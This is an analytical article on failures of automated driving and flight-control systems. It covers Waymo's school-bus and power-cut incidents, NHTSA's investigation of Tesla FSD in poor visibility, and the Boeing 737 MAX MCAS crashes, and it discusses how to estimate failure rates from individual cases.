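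At least one of these later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four before the Waymo car and one after. The November update could not have prevented a person's wrong answer, although software that recognised the signals reliably would not have needed that answer.

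On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. NHTSA says most of the reported incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

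Both statements can be true. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. Suppose the cars passed one bus a week before the update, and the following year contained 35 school weeks. If the update cut the rate by 70%, there would still be about 10 incidents after it, compared with nine before. Waymo's answer has a similar weakness, because the months since March include the summer holidays and incidents can go uncited. A fair test of the repair would compare incidents per stopped bus before and after the update, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published those figures.

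### Too many questions at once

Remote staff were also involved when Waymo cars stopped in the streets during San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, adding to the traffic jams. CBS News describes the cars as shutting down. Waymo said at the time that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for confirmation to a remote worker. The outage produced so many requests at once that answers came late, and the cars waited. Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could proceed with less delay.

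Suppose 30 workers each need 20 seconds per request, so together they answer 90 a minute. That may be enough on a normal day, but if 300 cars each send one request a minute, the backlog grows by 210 requests every minute.

Stopping is a sensible precaution for a single car that lacks information, but many cars stopped at the same junctions are a hazard and may block a fire engine. According to Waymo, the main problems were when the cars sent requests for help and how much help was available. Better perception would have reduced the number of requests, but it is unclear whether any network misclassified a traffic light.

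### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on the driver as its backup, so it has to warn the driver in time. FSD detects the road ahead with cameras alone. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to drop radar, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor. NHTSA began a preliminary investigation of this software in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility.

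In March 2026 the agency began an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents to examine. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software did not detect that conditions such as glare or dust had impaired the cameras, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more such crashes, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

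A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle needs 48 metres to stop with the brakes of the earlier example, and it travels another 42 metres if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The warning must therefore come at least 90 metres before the obstacle, or about 3.2 seconds before the car would otherwise hit it. A driver who has come to rely on the system will probably need longer.

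Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting of crashes.

In a letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA makes 24 requests. It asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training data contained, at what score the software raises an alarm, and how often the alarm was right or wrong. Investigators would ask these questions about a trained classifier, a network that sorts images into categories. If Tesla answers fully, investigators could distinguish a shortage of examples from a badly chosen alarm threshold.

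A more sensitive threshold misses fewer impairments but raises more false alarms. Suppose the cameras are impaired on 1,000 of 100,000 stretches of road. One threshold misses 300 of the impaired stretches and raises 100 false alarms on clear ones. A more sensitive threshold misses only 50 but raises 3,000 false alarms, so about three out of four warnings are wrong and drivers may start to ignore them. The letter includes questions about this trade-off and about why Tesla changed one warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, changes unrelated to what the network learned.

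Tesla's answer was due on 12 August. In late October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing, and NHTSA has not announced a recall for this fault.

### Which part failed

A recall filing describes what the car did wrong, but it rarely identifies the component responsible. Sorting the cases by the stages of driving shows how far the public information goes:

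| Case | Did the system detect the hazard? | What went wrong next |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | yes | the car slowed but did not stop |
| Freeway construction | not always | the software may have ranked other hazards higher |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | yes, the car stopped or slowed | new predictions set off the feature for clearing the way |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | it stopped, but asked whether the signals were active | a remote worker gave the wrong answer |
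| Power cut | unclear | requests for help piled up |
| Tesla in poor visibility | often not | the driver got a late warning or none |

Even when the stage is known, it is often unclear what kind of component was involved. A trained network usually predicts what other road users will do, so the change of August 2025 may have been a newly trained network, but Waymo's filing refers only to a changed "method". The priority between clearing the way and waiting for a bus could be a hand-written rule, a weight in a cost function or something the system learned from data. If it was a rule, a conventional planner with the same rule and the same predictions would also have driven past the bus.

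The type of repair doesn't show whether learned control failed either. A "software update" can change network weights or ordinary code. After the flood, Waymo changed where and when its cars may drive, which works regardless of what had failed inside the car. These cases therefore reveal weaknesses in whole systems, only some of which may lie in learned control. The Tesla case comes closest to a failure of learning, because it concerns how the system recognizes objects and conditions in camera images. But the decision to omit radar, the threshold and the design of the warning may all have contributed.

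In some crashes it is even uncertain whether the automation was on. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends reported that nobody had independently confirmed his account and that the car's data logs might show whether FSD was on.

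The school-bus case is also evidence that engineers can diagnose a system with learned parts. Waymo's engineers traced the failure to a specific interaction between two functions about a month after the first known incident. They could do this partly because the system separates prediction from the choice of what to do, unlike a single network that turns camera images into pedal commands.

### A predictable control law that crashed two airliners

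Conventional control can fail much more badly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which used a fixed law rather than a neural network. In certain phases of flight, it pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large.

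MCAS took this angle from a single sensor. On both flights the sensor read falsely high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. Anyone with the control law and the sensor reading could have calculated these commands in advance.

Investigators traced the accidents to assumptions Boeing had made when it assessed the design. Boeing had judged one sensor sufficient and had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement within seconds and counter it. In a 2019 report, the NTSB criticised the second assumption because Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without the many other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The pilots on the accident flights faced those alarms and the nose-down movement at the same time.

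Because the assumptions were explicit, engineers could correct them one by one. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The effect of the second sensor is easy to estimate. If a sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in a million, a single-sensor MCAS would act wrongly on about ten flights in ten million. If both sensors must fail for MCAS to act wrongly, and their failures are independent, the expected number is 0.00001. Icing or a maintenance error that affects both sensors would raise the true number, but engineers can examine those cases separately.

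Although MCAS was unsafe, its predictable behaviour let people trace the fault and check the repair once they knew where to look. Waymo's cars, by contrast, have a low and steady rate of injury crashes, but nobody outside the company could have calculated their individual failures beforehand. When a repair changes a network, engineers have to check it by testing, and the failures involving school buses and construction zones show how much those tests can miss.

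The comparison is not entirely fair, because several official inquiries into the 737 MAX accidents had access to flight recorders and internal documents, whereas most of what the public knows about Waymo's failures comes from the company's own short filings. Some of the difference in clarity reflects how deeply people investigated. Full access to Waymo's logs and code would probably show which component failed in each case. If it was a neural network, though, investigators might find only situations that the training data lacked, with no written assumption to correct.

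### From cases to frequencies

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure exists. The flood in San Antonio proved that a Waymo car could detect dangerous water and still drive on, however many floods other cars had avoided. Cases can also disprove a claim that a fault has been fixed. Cars entered construction zones in November, after the June update, which showed without any statistics that the repair was incomplete.

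Calculating how often a failure occurs requires knowing how many opportunities there were for it. Austin's 24 violations would be a failure rate of 2.4% if Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped school buses, and 0.024% if they had met 100,000. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall. The five other vehicles in Austin on 12 January illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is, since investigators chose that scene because a Waymo car was in it.

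The number of crashes can rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, although its crash rate per million miles was falling.

Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. The bus in the January case carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm, so the school district could document violations that caused no crash. A car that drives into deep water at night and makes it through may leave no public record. Having more reports about school buses than about floods therefore doesn't prove that the cars handle floods better.

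Nine crashes among 3.2 million Tesla vehicles cannot be converted into a crash rate for FSD without mileage figures. Many of those cars may rarely use FSD, and they spend only part of their time in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in every driving mode, which would give a crash rate for FSD as a whole. A rate for poor visibility would also require the number of FSD miles driven in such conditions. That number may be hard to determine because the software under investigation was supposed to detect those conditions.
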